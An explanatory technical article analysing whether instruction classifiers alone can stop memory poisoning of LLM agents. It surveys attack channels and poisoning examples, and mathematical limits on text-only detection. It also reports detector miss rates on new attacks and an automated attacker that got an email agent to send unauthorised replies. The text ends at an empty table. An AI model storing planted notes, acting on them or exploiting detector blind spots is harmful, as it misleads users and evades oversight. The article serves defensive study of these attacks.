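# Can an instruction classifier alone stop memory poisoning when the attack wording is new?

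## How agents store memories and where a classifier checks them

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like read files and web pages, send messages and run code. Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of short notes kept between conversations so that the user doesn't have to repeat preferences, project details and past corrections. Memory poisoning is an attack in which an outsider causes the agent to save false or harmful content, which then influences later sessions. One defence is an instruction classifier, a model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to contain an instruction planted for the agent. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the text.

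Classifiers learn from examples, and attackers can write sentences that resemble none of them. Whether a classifier can still stop memory poisoning by itself depends partly on which text it checks and when.

### Two notes, from writing to use

Nous Research's Hermes Agent keeps its memory in two small text files, according to its documentation, *Persistent Memory*. One holds up to 2,200 characters of notes about the agent's work and surroundings, and the other holds up to 1,375 characters about the user. If a user complains about long answers, the agent can call its memory tool to add a line saying that the user prefers concise responses. This step is the memory write. Retrieval happens at the start of the next session, when the software copies both files into the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's first message. The model then uses the memory by giving shorter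 answers. Hermes saves preferences without being asked, and the setting that makes it wait for the user's approval is off by default.

This example of a poisoned note is adapted from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). A user asks an assistant to summarise a marketing page, and the page leads the assistant to save a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks, though the user never said so. Weeks later, the same user asks for help with a shopping list, and the assistant retrieves the note and recommends the brand. The false note is stored in the same form as a genuine one, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false.

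Pulipaka and colleagues write this pipeline as two equations. Let M be the memory store and U the user's input, including any attached document. After the session the store is

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

where W is whatever mechanism writes memories. In a later session with input U′, the assistant's response is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)),

where R selects memories and G generates the response. The attack works only if W stores the false note, R selects it and G acts on it. W can be the assistant itself, calling a memory tool, or a separate memory manager that watches the conversation and picks out what to keep. R can put every stored note in front of the model, choose the notes most similar to the user's query, or leave the choice to another language model.

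Some attacks fail at each stage. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages on six models, with a language model selecting the memories. False notes about a user's preferences and beliefs were retrieved in 90–95% of later conversations on a related subject, but in only 3–8% of unrelated ones. When a note was retrieved, the model acted as the attacker intended in 42–85% of related conversations and at most 6% of unrelated ones. An attack that gets past a classifier can therefore still fail, so the classifier's miss rate (the share of attacks it lets through) is not the same as the rate of successful attacks.

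### Four ways a note gets written

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduce MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 memory-poisoning cases. They distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content.

The simplest way to put something in an agent's memory is to explicitly tell the agent to save it. That instruction usually comes from the user. But a language model receives the user's words and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them, so a command inside the page can work just as well.

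Another channel is a standing policy in the system prompt, such as one to save anything relevant or important. Under such a policy, any text the agent reads during a task can trigger a memory write if the model judges that it qualifies. A false statement that looks useful may be saved even if it contains no instruction.

Agents also write to memory when they summarise. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the history and saves the summary. It tends to treat repeated claims as important, so a claim that appears in several documents has a good chance of being kept, and the summary may leave out who made it.

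Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill. If an attacker slips a step into the task, that step becomes part of the procedure, and the agent repeats it on similar tasks. Dash and colleagues consider stored procedures a high-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does.

Only the explicit-instruction channel needs a command. In the other channels, the model infers what is worth keeping, and some agents save information much more freely than others. Dash and colleagues ran two agents on the same underlying model and got plain false facts into memory in 8.33% of cases for OpenClaw, an open personal assistant, and 64.50% for Hermes. They attribute the gap to Hermes's looser retention policy. Their account of Hermes does not quite match the product's documentation, however. They say its memory compacts at 2,200 characters, whereas Nous Research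 describes that figure as a hard limit, with an error when a write would exceed it and no automatic compaction. The two accounts may describe different versions, so it is safest to apply the percentages only to the version tested.

This list of four could be drawn up differently. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) includes memory sharing between agents as a way memories are written, which matters where one agent accepts another's notes.

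### Why one write is enough

In prompt injection, which is an older problem than memory poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while an assistant may recall a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Dash and colleagues add that the text of a prompt injection must be in the agent's context every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the memory-poisoning entry in the software-security organisation's list of agent risks also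 treats persistence as the central issue.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap because attackers often use an injected instruction to get the false note stored. This is why developers use prompt-injection detectors against memory poisoning. But a missed injection can have a longer effect if it writes to memory. An attacker who relies on repeated injections has to get past the classifier each time, whereas after a successful memory write the malicious document doesn't have to appear again, so a classifier that screens only documents may have no further chance to detect the attack.

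### What an instruction classifier does

A developer collects texts, labels each as harmless or as containing a planted instruction, and trains a classifier to give the second group higher scores. In use, the classifier assigns a text x a score s(x), say between 0 and 1, and blocks the text if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. The miss rate is the share of attacks with s(x) < t, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts with s(x) ≥ t. Lowering t never raises the miss rate or lowers the false-positive rate. Judging a classifier requires both rates, because one that blocks every text has a miss rate of zero.

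False positives matter a lot because nearly all of an agent's traffic is harmless. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran memory defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that screened each turn before storage blocked 0.4% of turns. A similar check at retrieval dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory as a result. A blind audit found that 48 of 50 sampled drops were unjustified. Even so, Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy in the agent's answers, with margins of roughly two to five percentage points.

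Three kinds of detector are called classifiers or do the same job. One kind is the small trained classifier, which needs little enough compute to run on everything. PIGuard, one of the detectors in the MPBench study, has 86 million parameters. It learned to detect attacks largely from labelled examples, so the question of new wording applies most directly to it.

Alternatively, a developer can prompt a general language model to judge the text. Bhowmik's screen does this, labelling each turn SUSPICIOUS or BENIGN, and PromptArmor, also in the MPBench study, uses a 70-billion-parameter model in the same way. Such a judge has broad knowledge of language and may recognise an attack without having seen labelled examples of it, but the hostile text it reads may also manipulate it. The design in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) therefore uses two judges. One scores a proposed memory on seven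 points, and the other looks for signs that a prompt injection has compromised the first. Only one of the seven points concerns instructions, and another concerns the memory's source, so this design is more than an instruction classifier.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input rather than the text itself. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to distinguish a model's activations on documents with planted memory instructions from its activations on harmless documents. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that pays to use a closed model through an API usually lacks. It also needs labelled examples, so new attacks are still a problem.

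### Where the check sits

Any of these detectors can check the incoming document, the proposed memory or the retrieved memory, though a probe needs a model to process the text at that point.

A detector that checks a document before the agent reads it has the full original wording, including any command, but no information about how the agent will interpret it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, a language model that tries to find and remove the malicious passage.

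A check on the proposed memory examines what the agent would store, but the original wording may be lost by then. If a page commands the assistant to remember a preference, the resulting note may state only that the user has that preference. An instruction classifier could easily catch the command on the page, but the note is harder to catch because it no longer contains a command. Hermes runs a check at this stage, and Nous Research says it blocks entries that match known threat patterns. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only those that score high enough. At retrieval, the scheme discounts older entries and then applies a threshold again.

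Retrieval is the last point at which a classifier can check a memory before the agent uses it, but the classifier can also have the least evidence there. The retrieval check in Bhowmik's experiment classified each memory on its own, without the user's question or the conversation the memory came from. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which an attacker exploits this isolation by spreading a false claim over several notes. Each note is plausible alone, and they mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. In these cases, a detector that checks one note at a time has no harmful text to find, whether it runs when notes are written or when they are retrieved.

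### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if its text contains a marker that a classifier could detect in the raw input, especially a command. A harmless example is a page that tells the assistant to remember that its reader likes a certain lemonade. A weak-signal attack contains no command and reads like an ordinary fact, policy or past experience. The same page might mention in passing that the reader's household usually orders the lemonade, and an agent that stores memories freely might save that. All the detectors in the MPBench study caught fewer weak-signal attacks than strong-signal ones.

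Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, and all of them contained commands such as "remember". The attempts came from links that fill in a request to an assistant. Because a request is always an instruction, these attempts don't show that all real attackers use such explicit commands.

The line between the categories is also less clear than their names suggest. One of Dash and colleagues' weak-signal examples contains the phrase "the user requires", which they list as a marker of explicit commands. They class repetition attacks as strong-signal, but their template for generating them allows a version in the document's natural voice. Text without a command can also look suspicious for other reasons. Gao and colleagues treat a bare false statement about a changed server address as their easy case, reasoning that a check when the memory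 is written could recognise it as harmful. A judge that tests plausibility might do so, but strictly speaking the statement contains no instruction for an instruction classifier to detect.

### What the question asks

"Alone" means that the classifier is the only purpose-built barrier. The system does not record where memories came from, ask the user to approve each write or specially limit what the agent may do with a memory. The underlying model can still resist attacks, sometimes strongly. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues without added defences, attacks aimed at later agent actions produced a stored memory in 91.5% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 6.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each using a memory tool. If a classifier were tested in front of Claude Sonnet 4.6, it might be credited with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

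"Stop" can mean that no attack ever succeeds, a claim that a single counterexample would refute. It can also mean that the success rate stays below a stated limit, for a stated kind of attacker and at a tolerable false-positive rate. Testing this weaker claim requires measurement, because one successful attack doesn't refute it. Studies also define success differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the false content enters memory, and they measure its later influence separately. Gao and colleagues mainly measure whether the agent's later behaviour changes.

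A classifier with a low miss rate per attempt may still protect poorly when one successful write is enough to poison the memory. If it misses a fraction m of attempts, and n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 1% and n = 100, this is about 63%. Independence is a simplification because a fixed classifier gives identical text the same score every time, so resending it gains nothing, and similar wordings tend to fail together. But an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after learning how the defence responds, may do better than the formula implies.

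A novel phrasing is one that neither appears in the classifier's training examples nor closely paraphrases any of them. It may still belong to a familiar attack family, a group of attacks that share a template or strategy but differ in details. Gao and colleagues treated the family as the unit of coverage. They drew up 900 families, expanded them into 12,760 differently worded cases and kept 1,227 after filtering and human review. If a developer trains a classifier on some wordings from a family and tests it on others, a good result shows that it can handle rewording but is little evidence that it can handle new strategies. A prompted judge may have no list of training attacks, only a vast and usually unpublished body of training text, so outsiders can seldom establish that a wording was new to it.

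A classifier can then miss a new attack for either of two reasons. The text may contain an instruction in a form the classifier has not learned to recognise, and training on more varied examples may help. Or the text may contain a false note but no instruction. More examples of instructions may not help with this, because a false note can be the same kind of sentence as a true one.

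## What can be proved about a classifier that sees only the text

Suppose a company's assistant is about to store the sentence "Expense claims above £200 need approval from the finance team." The assistant should store it if an administrator wrote it, but not if the company has no such rule and an outsider planted the sentence in a supplier's document. A classifier that receives only the sentence must treat both cases alike because the words are the same, so it will either block a true policy or let a false one through.

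This argument's two premises are that the same text can occur as a true memory and as a false one, and that the classifier's decision depends only on the text. Let p be the probability that the classifier blocks the text. With a fixed threshold, p is 0 or 1, and with some randomness it can lie in between. The chance of an error is p when the administrator wrote the text and 1 − p when the attacker did. Further training can change p, but the two chances always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

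Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a theorem about agents that must decide whether to act, given some verified evidence and some unverified claims. The theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one where the action is appropriate and one where an attacker has made it seem appropriate. It applies to memory poisoning when the action is storing a sentence. The theorem does not establish that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and a trusted check that could tell the two apart would remove the problem.

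For memories, such pairs are easy to find, because almost any stored fact could have been otherwise. In an example from *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a user has 20 Spotify playlists and a poisoned note gives the number as 15. Karunanidhi ran 360 plain false notes through a screen that combines fixed rules with a language-model classifier. It blocked none of them, although it detected 83.2% of the attacks in a benchmark of hidden instructions. The screen is his own company's product, so he had no obvious motive to make it look weak. One screen's failure can't show that every screen would fail, so that conclusion rests on his argument that a screen must already have the right number to recognise the wrong one. If an earlier note gave the number as 20, a check against existing memories could find the contradiction, though it might not be able to tell which note was out of date.

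The identical-text argument is consistent with a low overall error rate. If one in 1,000 appearances of the expense sentence is malicious, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always letting the sentence through. It is then right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack.

Two broader impossibility results are less useful here. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that if a model represents instructions and data in the same way internally, no mechanism inside it can guarantee that only authorised text controls its behaviour. This rules out perfect prevention but leaves room for useful mitigation. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a defence that rewrites prompts can't make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. A classifier with a threshold doesn't meet the first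 condition, since it can block one text and pass another that is almost the same. Neither result gives a miss rate for memory poisoning.

### Giving the classifier the source and the conversation

The argument above doesn't apply if the classifier receives the expense sentence with a reliable source label, such as "administrator" or "outside document", because the two inputs are no longer identical. But the classifier is then not working alone, since it relies on a record of where the memory came from. Once the system has that record, a simple rule about which sources may set policy could prevent much of the poisoning.

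The label also has to come from outside the text, because an attacker can write "from the finance team" as easily as the finance team can. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studies this in a formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, small enough for a program to check every reachable state. In the model, a gate decides whether a memory may lead to a consequential action such as a payment. When the gate relies on the memory's content, or on a history that can be derived from the content, the program finds a three-step failure: the agent stores an untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. A gate that relies on the channel through which the text first arrived is safe in all 3,270 reachable states. It lets untrusted memories lead to consequential actions only after confirmation from two independent trusted sources or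 from the user.

Louck's guarantee depends on correct channel labels, and it covers actions but not answers biased by a false memory. The negative result can apply only to gates that let some harmless-looking memories lead to action, because a gate that refused every action would be perfectly safe.

A classifier that checks notes after the agent has written them can't reliably identify their source from the wording. In one set of tests in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), 95.8–100% of outside content read like part of the user's own history after the agent summarized it.

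Access to the whole conversation helps a classifier catch some false notes. In the earlier drinks brand example, the classifier could check whether the user ever expressed that preference. The conversation would help less with the expense rule, which a user might never have mentioned even if it were real.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much a classifier loses without the user's side of the exchange. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other merely invited a reply. Meta's classifiers Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 received only the emails. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen email with the claim scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, was 0.43 and 0.59 respectively, where guessing gives 0.5. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because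 the emails in a pair were not identical. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise claims of authority from the text alone, but it couldn't learn from the email whether a claim is true.

### How much attacks and harmless texts overlap

Most attacks are not word-for-word copies of harmless texts, so a more general limit has to allow for partial overlap. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of attack texts and P₀ that of harmless texts. The total variation distance between them is

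TV(P₁, P₀) = max |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|,

where the maximum is over all sets of texts A. (Strictly it is a supremum, since the largest value might only be approached.) The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

For example, suppose a classifier can tell only whether a text is a command, a policy or a fact. Suppose also that 50% of attacks are commands, 30% are policies and 20% are facts, and that the shares among harmless texts are 2%, 38% and 60%. Only commands are more common among attacks than among harmless texts, so the difference is largest when A is the set of commands, and the distance is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48.

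The limit on detection follows almost at once. Let A be the set of texts that the classifier blocks. Its detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-positive rate is P₀(A), so

detection rate − false-positive rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₁, P₀).

This holds for a classifier of any size with any training, as long as its decision depends only on the text. If the decision is partly random, averaging over the randomness gives the same result. When the distributions are identical, the detection rate can't exceed the false-positive rate, so the classifier does no better than blocking texts at random. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the same inequality to systems that monitor agents, where it covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records. If a classifier also receives the source, the relevant distance is therefore between the distributions of text-and-source pairs. That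 distance is at least as large as the distance for text alone, so the ceiling on detection can rise.

Now suppose that half of all attacks contain obvious commands and are at distance 0.95 from harmless texts, while the other half read like ordinary facts and are at distance 0.30. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier can detect at most 96% of the first group and 31% of the second. Its overall detection rate is at most

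0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 31% = 63.5%.

If 90% of the attacks in a test contained obvious commands, the detection rate could be at most 89.5%. If attackers then stopped using such commands, that maximum would fall to 31%, even if the classifier stayed the same. A detection rate therefore means little unless readers also know the mix of attacks in the test.

At a particular threshold, a classifier may fall well short of even these upper bounds. In the example with three kinds of text, a classifier limited to a 1% false-positive rate can do no better than block half the commands at random. It then detects 25% of attacks, although the inequality allows 49%. Bounds of this kind can still be tight. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case, for detectors of machine-written text, that exactly reaches a closely related total-variation bound.

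### Blocking every doubtful text

A developer could accept more false positives and block anything doubtful. The same inequality gives the minimum false positive rate for a given detection rate. To detect 90% of attacks at distance 0.30, a classifier must block at least 60% of harmless texts.

Real detectors can wrongly flag many harmless texts well before that point. Karunanidhi tested two detectors built on DeBERTa, a small language model, on harmless sentences that contain words common in injections, and both flagged 42.8% of them. He concludes that such a detector would refuse roughly two in five harmless memories about security topics, which assumes that real memories resemble these deliberately difficult sentences. The same detectors flagged about 4% of ordinary instructions and simulated memory entries.

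An average can also hide differences between users. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticises theoretical limits on AI-text detection for assuming one known distribution of human writing, when it varies between people and is unknown for each person. A classifier that screens memory may likewise block far more notes from a security engineer who often writes about passwords and overrides than from the average user.

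Blocking texts the classifier is unsure about also works only if it is unsure about the attacks it misses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors to give about 1% false positives on a standard dataset, then tested them on other kinds of attack. Each detector's average confidence that the attacks it missed were harmless was always between 0.99 and 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors gave most of those attacks an attack score close to zero, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

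### What the distance could be in practice

The values 0.95 and 0.30 are illustrations. Nobody has measured the total variation distance between all attempts at memory poisoning and all harmless memory writes. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) explains that one can't accurately estimate this distance from finite samples if the distributions could be anything.

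A large distance is easier to prove than a small one. If a classifier detects 83% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless texts, and sampling error is negligible, the distance between the two populations must be at least 0.82. A classifier that detects almost no attacks doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might detect them. Proving that requires an argument about how the texts were produced. For example, if an attacker takes ordinary notes and changes only a number, there is good reason to expect the two populations to overlap heavily.

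A defender might also judge many texts from one source together, since small differences add up. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if single texts from two sources are at distance δ, then collections of n independent texts are at distance at least 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.30 and n = 100, this bound is about 0.98, so 100 texts could be easy to classify together even when each one is hard to classify alone. This has limited value against memory poisoning, because an attacker may need only one successful write. The classifier would also need to know which texts came from the same source, which again requires a source record.

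### When the attacks change

So far the attacks have come from one fixed distribution. Novel phrasing adds distribution shift, a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use. The same reasoning applies. Keep the classifier and threshold fixed, and let B be the set of texts it lets through. Its miss rate is P_old(B) on old attacks and P_new(B) on new ones. Therefore

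new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + TV(P_old, P_new).

If the classifier misses 2% of old attacks and the distance is 0.4, it can miss up to 42% of new ones, though it may still miss 2% or fewer. Suppose every old attack mentioned invoices and every new one mentions travel. The two sets have no text in common, so their distance is 1 and the inequality allows a miss rate of 100%. Yet a classifier that detects commands regardless of topic might do as well on the new attacks as it did on the old ones.

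Versions of this bound have existed for years in research on domain adaptation, the problem of when a model trained on one kind of data will work on another. They cover all errors, including false positives, and have an extra term for cases where the correct label for the same text has changed. For attacks alone this term disappears, because every text in both sets is an attack by definition. It matters again when harmless texts are included, because "The user has 15 playlists" may be true and harmless in the training data but false when an attacker plants it later. Ben-David and colleagues use a distance twice as large as total variation, so the same 0.4 would add 80 percentage points. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derives the tighter form without the factor of two.

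Ben-David and colleagues give a more useful bound by ignoring differences that the chosen type of classifier could never express. Leaving out a term for sample size, it is

new error ≤ old error + d/2 + λ.

Here d measures how different the old and new texts are to classifiers of that type, and it can be estimated from unlabelled samples. The term λ is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single classifier of that type can achieve. If the old error is 2%, d/2 is 10% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 15%.

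The two reasons for missing a new attack affect λ differently. If the new attacks contain instructions in an unfamiliar form, a single classifier may be able to detect both old and new attacks. If so, λ is small, and training on more varied examples has a good chance of finding that classifier. If the new attacks are false facts with the same wording as true ones, every text-only classifier misclassifies one or the other. When such texts make up much of the new data and are split fairly evenly between true and false, λ is large and the bound is weak.

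Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, unless both d and λ in this bound are small, no learning method has a general guarantee of success without labelled examples from the new distribution. This holds even if the method has unlabelled new examples and the correct label for any given text never changes. One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. Every second point is in the training data with label 0, and the points between them are the new data with label 1. A classifier that can only divide the line at one place can barely distinguish the two sets, so it can make no errors on the training points and still be wrong on nearly every new one.

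This is an artificial worst case, with only one label in the training data, but it shows why a developer can't certify a classifier against new attacks using old attacks and unlabelled traffic alone. The developer also needs a reason to believe that the classifier will work on new attacks as it did on old ones, and the most direct way to check is to label some new attacks and test the classifier on them. In Biswas's tests, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

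### Many attempts against one memory

These rates describe a single text, but an attacker can send many. If the classifier misses 5% of attacks, the formula given earlier puts the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through at 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the miss rate per attempt would have to be about 0.26%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this requires a total variation distance of at least 0.987 between attacks and harmless texts.

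If the attempts are fully correlated, as when an attacker keeps resending one text, either all 20 get through or none does, and the chance that at least one gets through stays at 5%. If an attacker instead tries each of four strategies five times, and attempts within a strategy succeed or fail together but the strategies are independent, the number of strategies matters more than the number of messages, and the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

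The near-zero scores Biswas found suggest that slight variations on a missed attack will often be missed too. An attacker therefore gains less from slightly rewording an attack that the classifier catches, but can reuse a wording that gets through. Suppose an attacker sends one text to 20 companies with the same classifier and threshold. The chance that it gets through at any of them is only 5%, but if it does, it gets through at all 20. The expected number of misses is one, the same as with independent attempts.

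The defender can also do worse than if the attempts were independent. If exactly one of the 20 attempts always gets through, the average miss rate is 5% and the attacker is certain to succeed. An attacker may get closer to this case by using each failure to choose what to try next. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an automated attacker up to 45 emails in each of 150 scenarios and let it revise them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written without such revision. The attacker was trying to make an email agent send an unauthorised reply, so these figures are not miss rates for a classifier, but they show that a test with fixed attacks can greatly understate what an attacker who revises can achieve.

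### Few attacks among many writes

Repeated attempts against one target are compatible with attacks being rare overall. Suppose that one memory write in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier detects 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million writes, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier blocks 90 of the malicious writes and about 9,999 of the harmless ones, so the share of its alarms that are real is

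90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

The classifier still stops nine attacks out of ten. But a person reviewing its alarms would face about 112 of them for every real attack, and a tired reviewer may start to approve them automatically. If nobody reviews them, the agent loses about 1% of its legitimate memories. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Karunanidhi's screen refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary conversation turns (0.088%) because it mistook them for leaked passwords or other credentials. Even at that rate, about nine alarms in ten would be false.

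The rarity of attacks also affects how a classifier should treat a plain statement of fact. If one write in 10,000 is malicious, a text must be about 10,000 times as common among attacks as among harmless writes before it is more likely than not to be an attack. An unusual command addressed to the agent might reach that ratio, but an ordinary-looking sentence about expense approval almost certainly would not.

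The figure of one in 10,000 is only an assumption. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted injections on public web pages, but it searched for known textual patterns and describes its count as a lower bound. Even an exact rate for web pages would not be a rate for memory writes. A person targeted by an attacker may face a much higher rate. If one write in 100 is malicious, about 48% of the same classifier's alarms are real.

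## Tests of prompt-injection classifiers on attacks unlike their training data

Mathematically, a classifier's miss rate could be much higher on new attacks, but only experiments can show whether this happens with real classifiers. Researchers have mostly run these experiments on prompt injection in general rather than on memory poisoning.

These results apply best to a system that screens documents before the agent reads them, when the attacker's document contains a command to remember something. A classifier that often misses commands hidden in emails will probably miss some of those too. The results apply poorly to false statements that contain no command, because almost all the attacks in these tests contain an instruction or a forbidden request. Better training might fix most of the misses in these tests for the same reason. The experiments also don't measure whether an agent stores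 anything, and their harmless texts are mostly chat prompts, emails and documents rather than short notes, so their error rates don't estimate how often a classifier would err in a memory system.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers usually train a classifier on a random portion of a collection of labelled texts and test it on the rest. Both portions come from the same sources, which can make the test too easy. Suppose every attack comes from a game in which players try to extract a password, and every harmless text is an office email. A classifier that has learned only to recognise emails will get a perfect score on the test, but it will let through any attack written as an email.

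In leave-one-dataset-out testing, which is stricter, the developer trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include injections hidden in emails and tool results, but also attempts to extract a password, openly harmful requests, and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). Fomin trained probes, so the main results don't directly concern text classifiers.

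A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin left whole datasets out of training. The chance that a randomly chosen attack scored lower than a randomly chosen harmless text therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points for probes on three other models.

Some of this drop may come from how Fomin combined the scores. The figure of 0.912 pools the results for all the datasets, so it often compares an attack scored by one probe with a harmless text scored by another, and probes trained on different data may not use the same scale. Mismatched scales would be a problem for a developer who needs a single threshold, but they would not mean that the probes fail to tell attacks from harmless texts.

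The effect also varied a lot between datasets. On one called SafeGuard, accuracy was 97.9% when the probe had trained on other texts from the same dataset and 96.7% when it had not. On another, jayavibhav, the two figures were 94.5% and 69.1%. (They come from different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.)

The attacks most relevant to memory poisoning are indirect ones, which sit in content that the agent reads. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious tool results, without training on any of them. It caught 71.4% of the attacks in LLMail, a dataset of malicious emails. Its accuracy was 63.1% on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, and in which 95% of the texts are attacks. Excluding InjecAgent, the probe caught about two thirds of indirect attacks and blocked 6.8% of harmless texts. Raising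 the threshold to 0.9 cut the false-positive rate to 3.7% and the detection rate to 53.1%.

Even the excellent result on InjecAgent depended on the underlying model. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the same attacks. Both probes had near-perfect scores on random splits, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the failure to a developer who saw the first result and then switched models.

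Existing text classifiers also had trouble with indirect attacks. Fomin found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them, compared with 20.5% for the probe, both at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. A ProtectAI classifier caught 8.0% and blocked 4.2% of harmless texts. A Deepset classifier caught nearly all the attacks but also blocked 82.4% of harmless texts, which would make an agent close to useless.

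A prompted judge doesn't depend on a list of labelled attacks, but in Fomin's tests the wording of its prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of classifier. When Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts, its detection rate on indirect attacks ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest detection rate told the model to act as a security analyst, and with it the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

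### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier relies on something that predicts the right label in the training data but not elsewhere, as in the email example above. A classifier could learn many shortcuts from Fomin's data, because 11 of the 17 datasets used in the leave-one-out tests are either all malicious or all harmless. For texts in those 11, the source dataset is enough to determine the label. (There were originally 18 datasets, but Fomin merged two that shared a system prompt.)

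The probes had access to information about which dataset a text came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a text's dataset from a language model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing. Fomin then examined the 50 features with the most weight in one of the attack classifiers. Of these, 14 lost more than half their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training, which suggests that their usefulness depended on that dataset.

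When Fomin removed these 14 features, the average AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because the classifier used other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the poor results on new datasets. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One of them, which removed the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Those parts therefore seem to help detect some attacks too.

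A developer who retrains a classifier on memory-poisoning examples faces a similar risk. If one program generated all the poisoned notes and the harmless notes came from somewhere else, the classifier could learn to recognize the program's style instead of the poisoning. Splitting the notes randomly into training and test sets wouldn't reveal this, because the poisoned notes in both sets would come from the same program.

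### Carrying a threshold over to new attacks

A classifier also needs a threshold, and the best one can differ greatly between datasets. In Fomin's tests, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. A developer normally has to choose a threshold before seeing the new attacks, and Biswas tested how well a threshold chosen this way works on them.

Biswas tested ProtectAI's classifier and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2. He set each classifier's threshold to block 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a public dataset of direct injections, where the attack is the whole prompt. He then used the same thresholds on other attacks, both jailbreaks and instructions from BIPIA, which he appended to emails and tables. The BIPIA instructions included 60 requests for harmful content such as scams and 150 innocent-looking changes to the model's task, such as answering in another language.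 He also tested a prompted judge, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its threshold set the same way.

The table gives the miss rate for each kind of attack in Biswas's tests, with the false-positive rate on the accompanying harmless texts in brackets.

| Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
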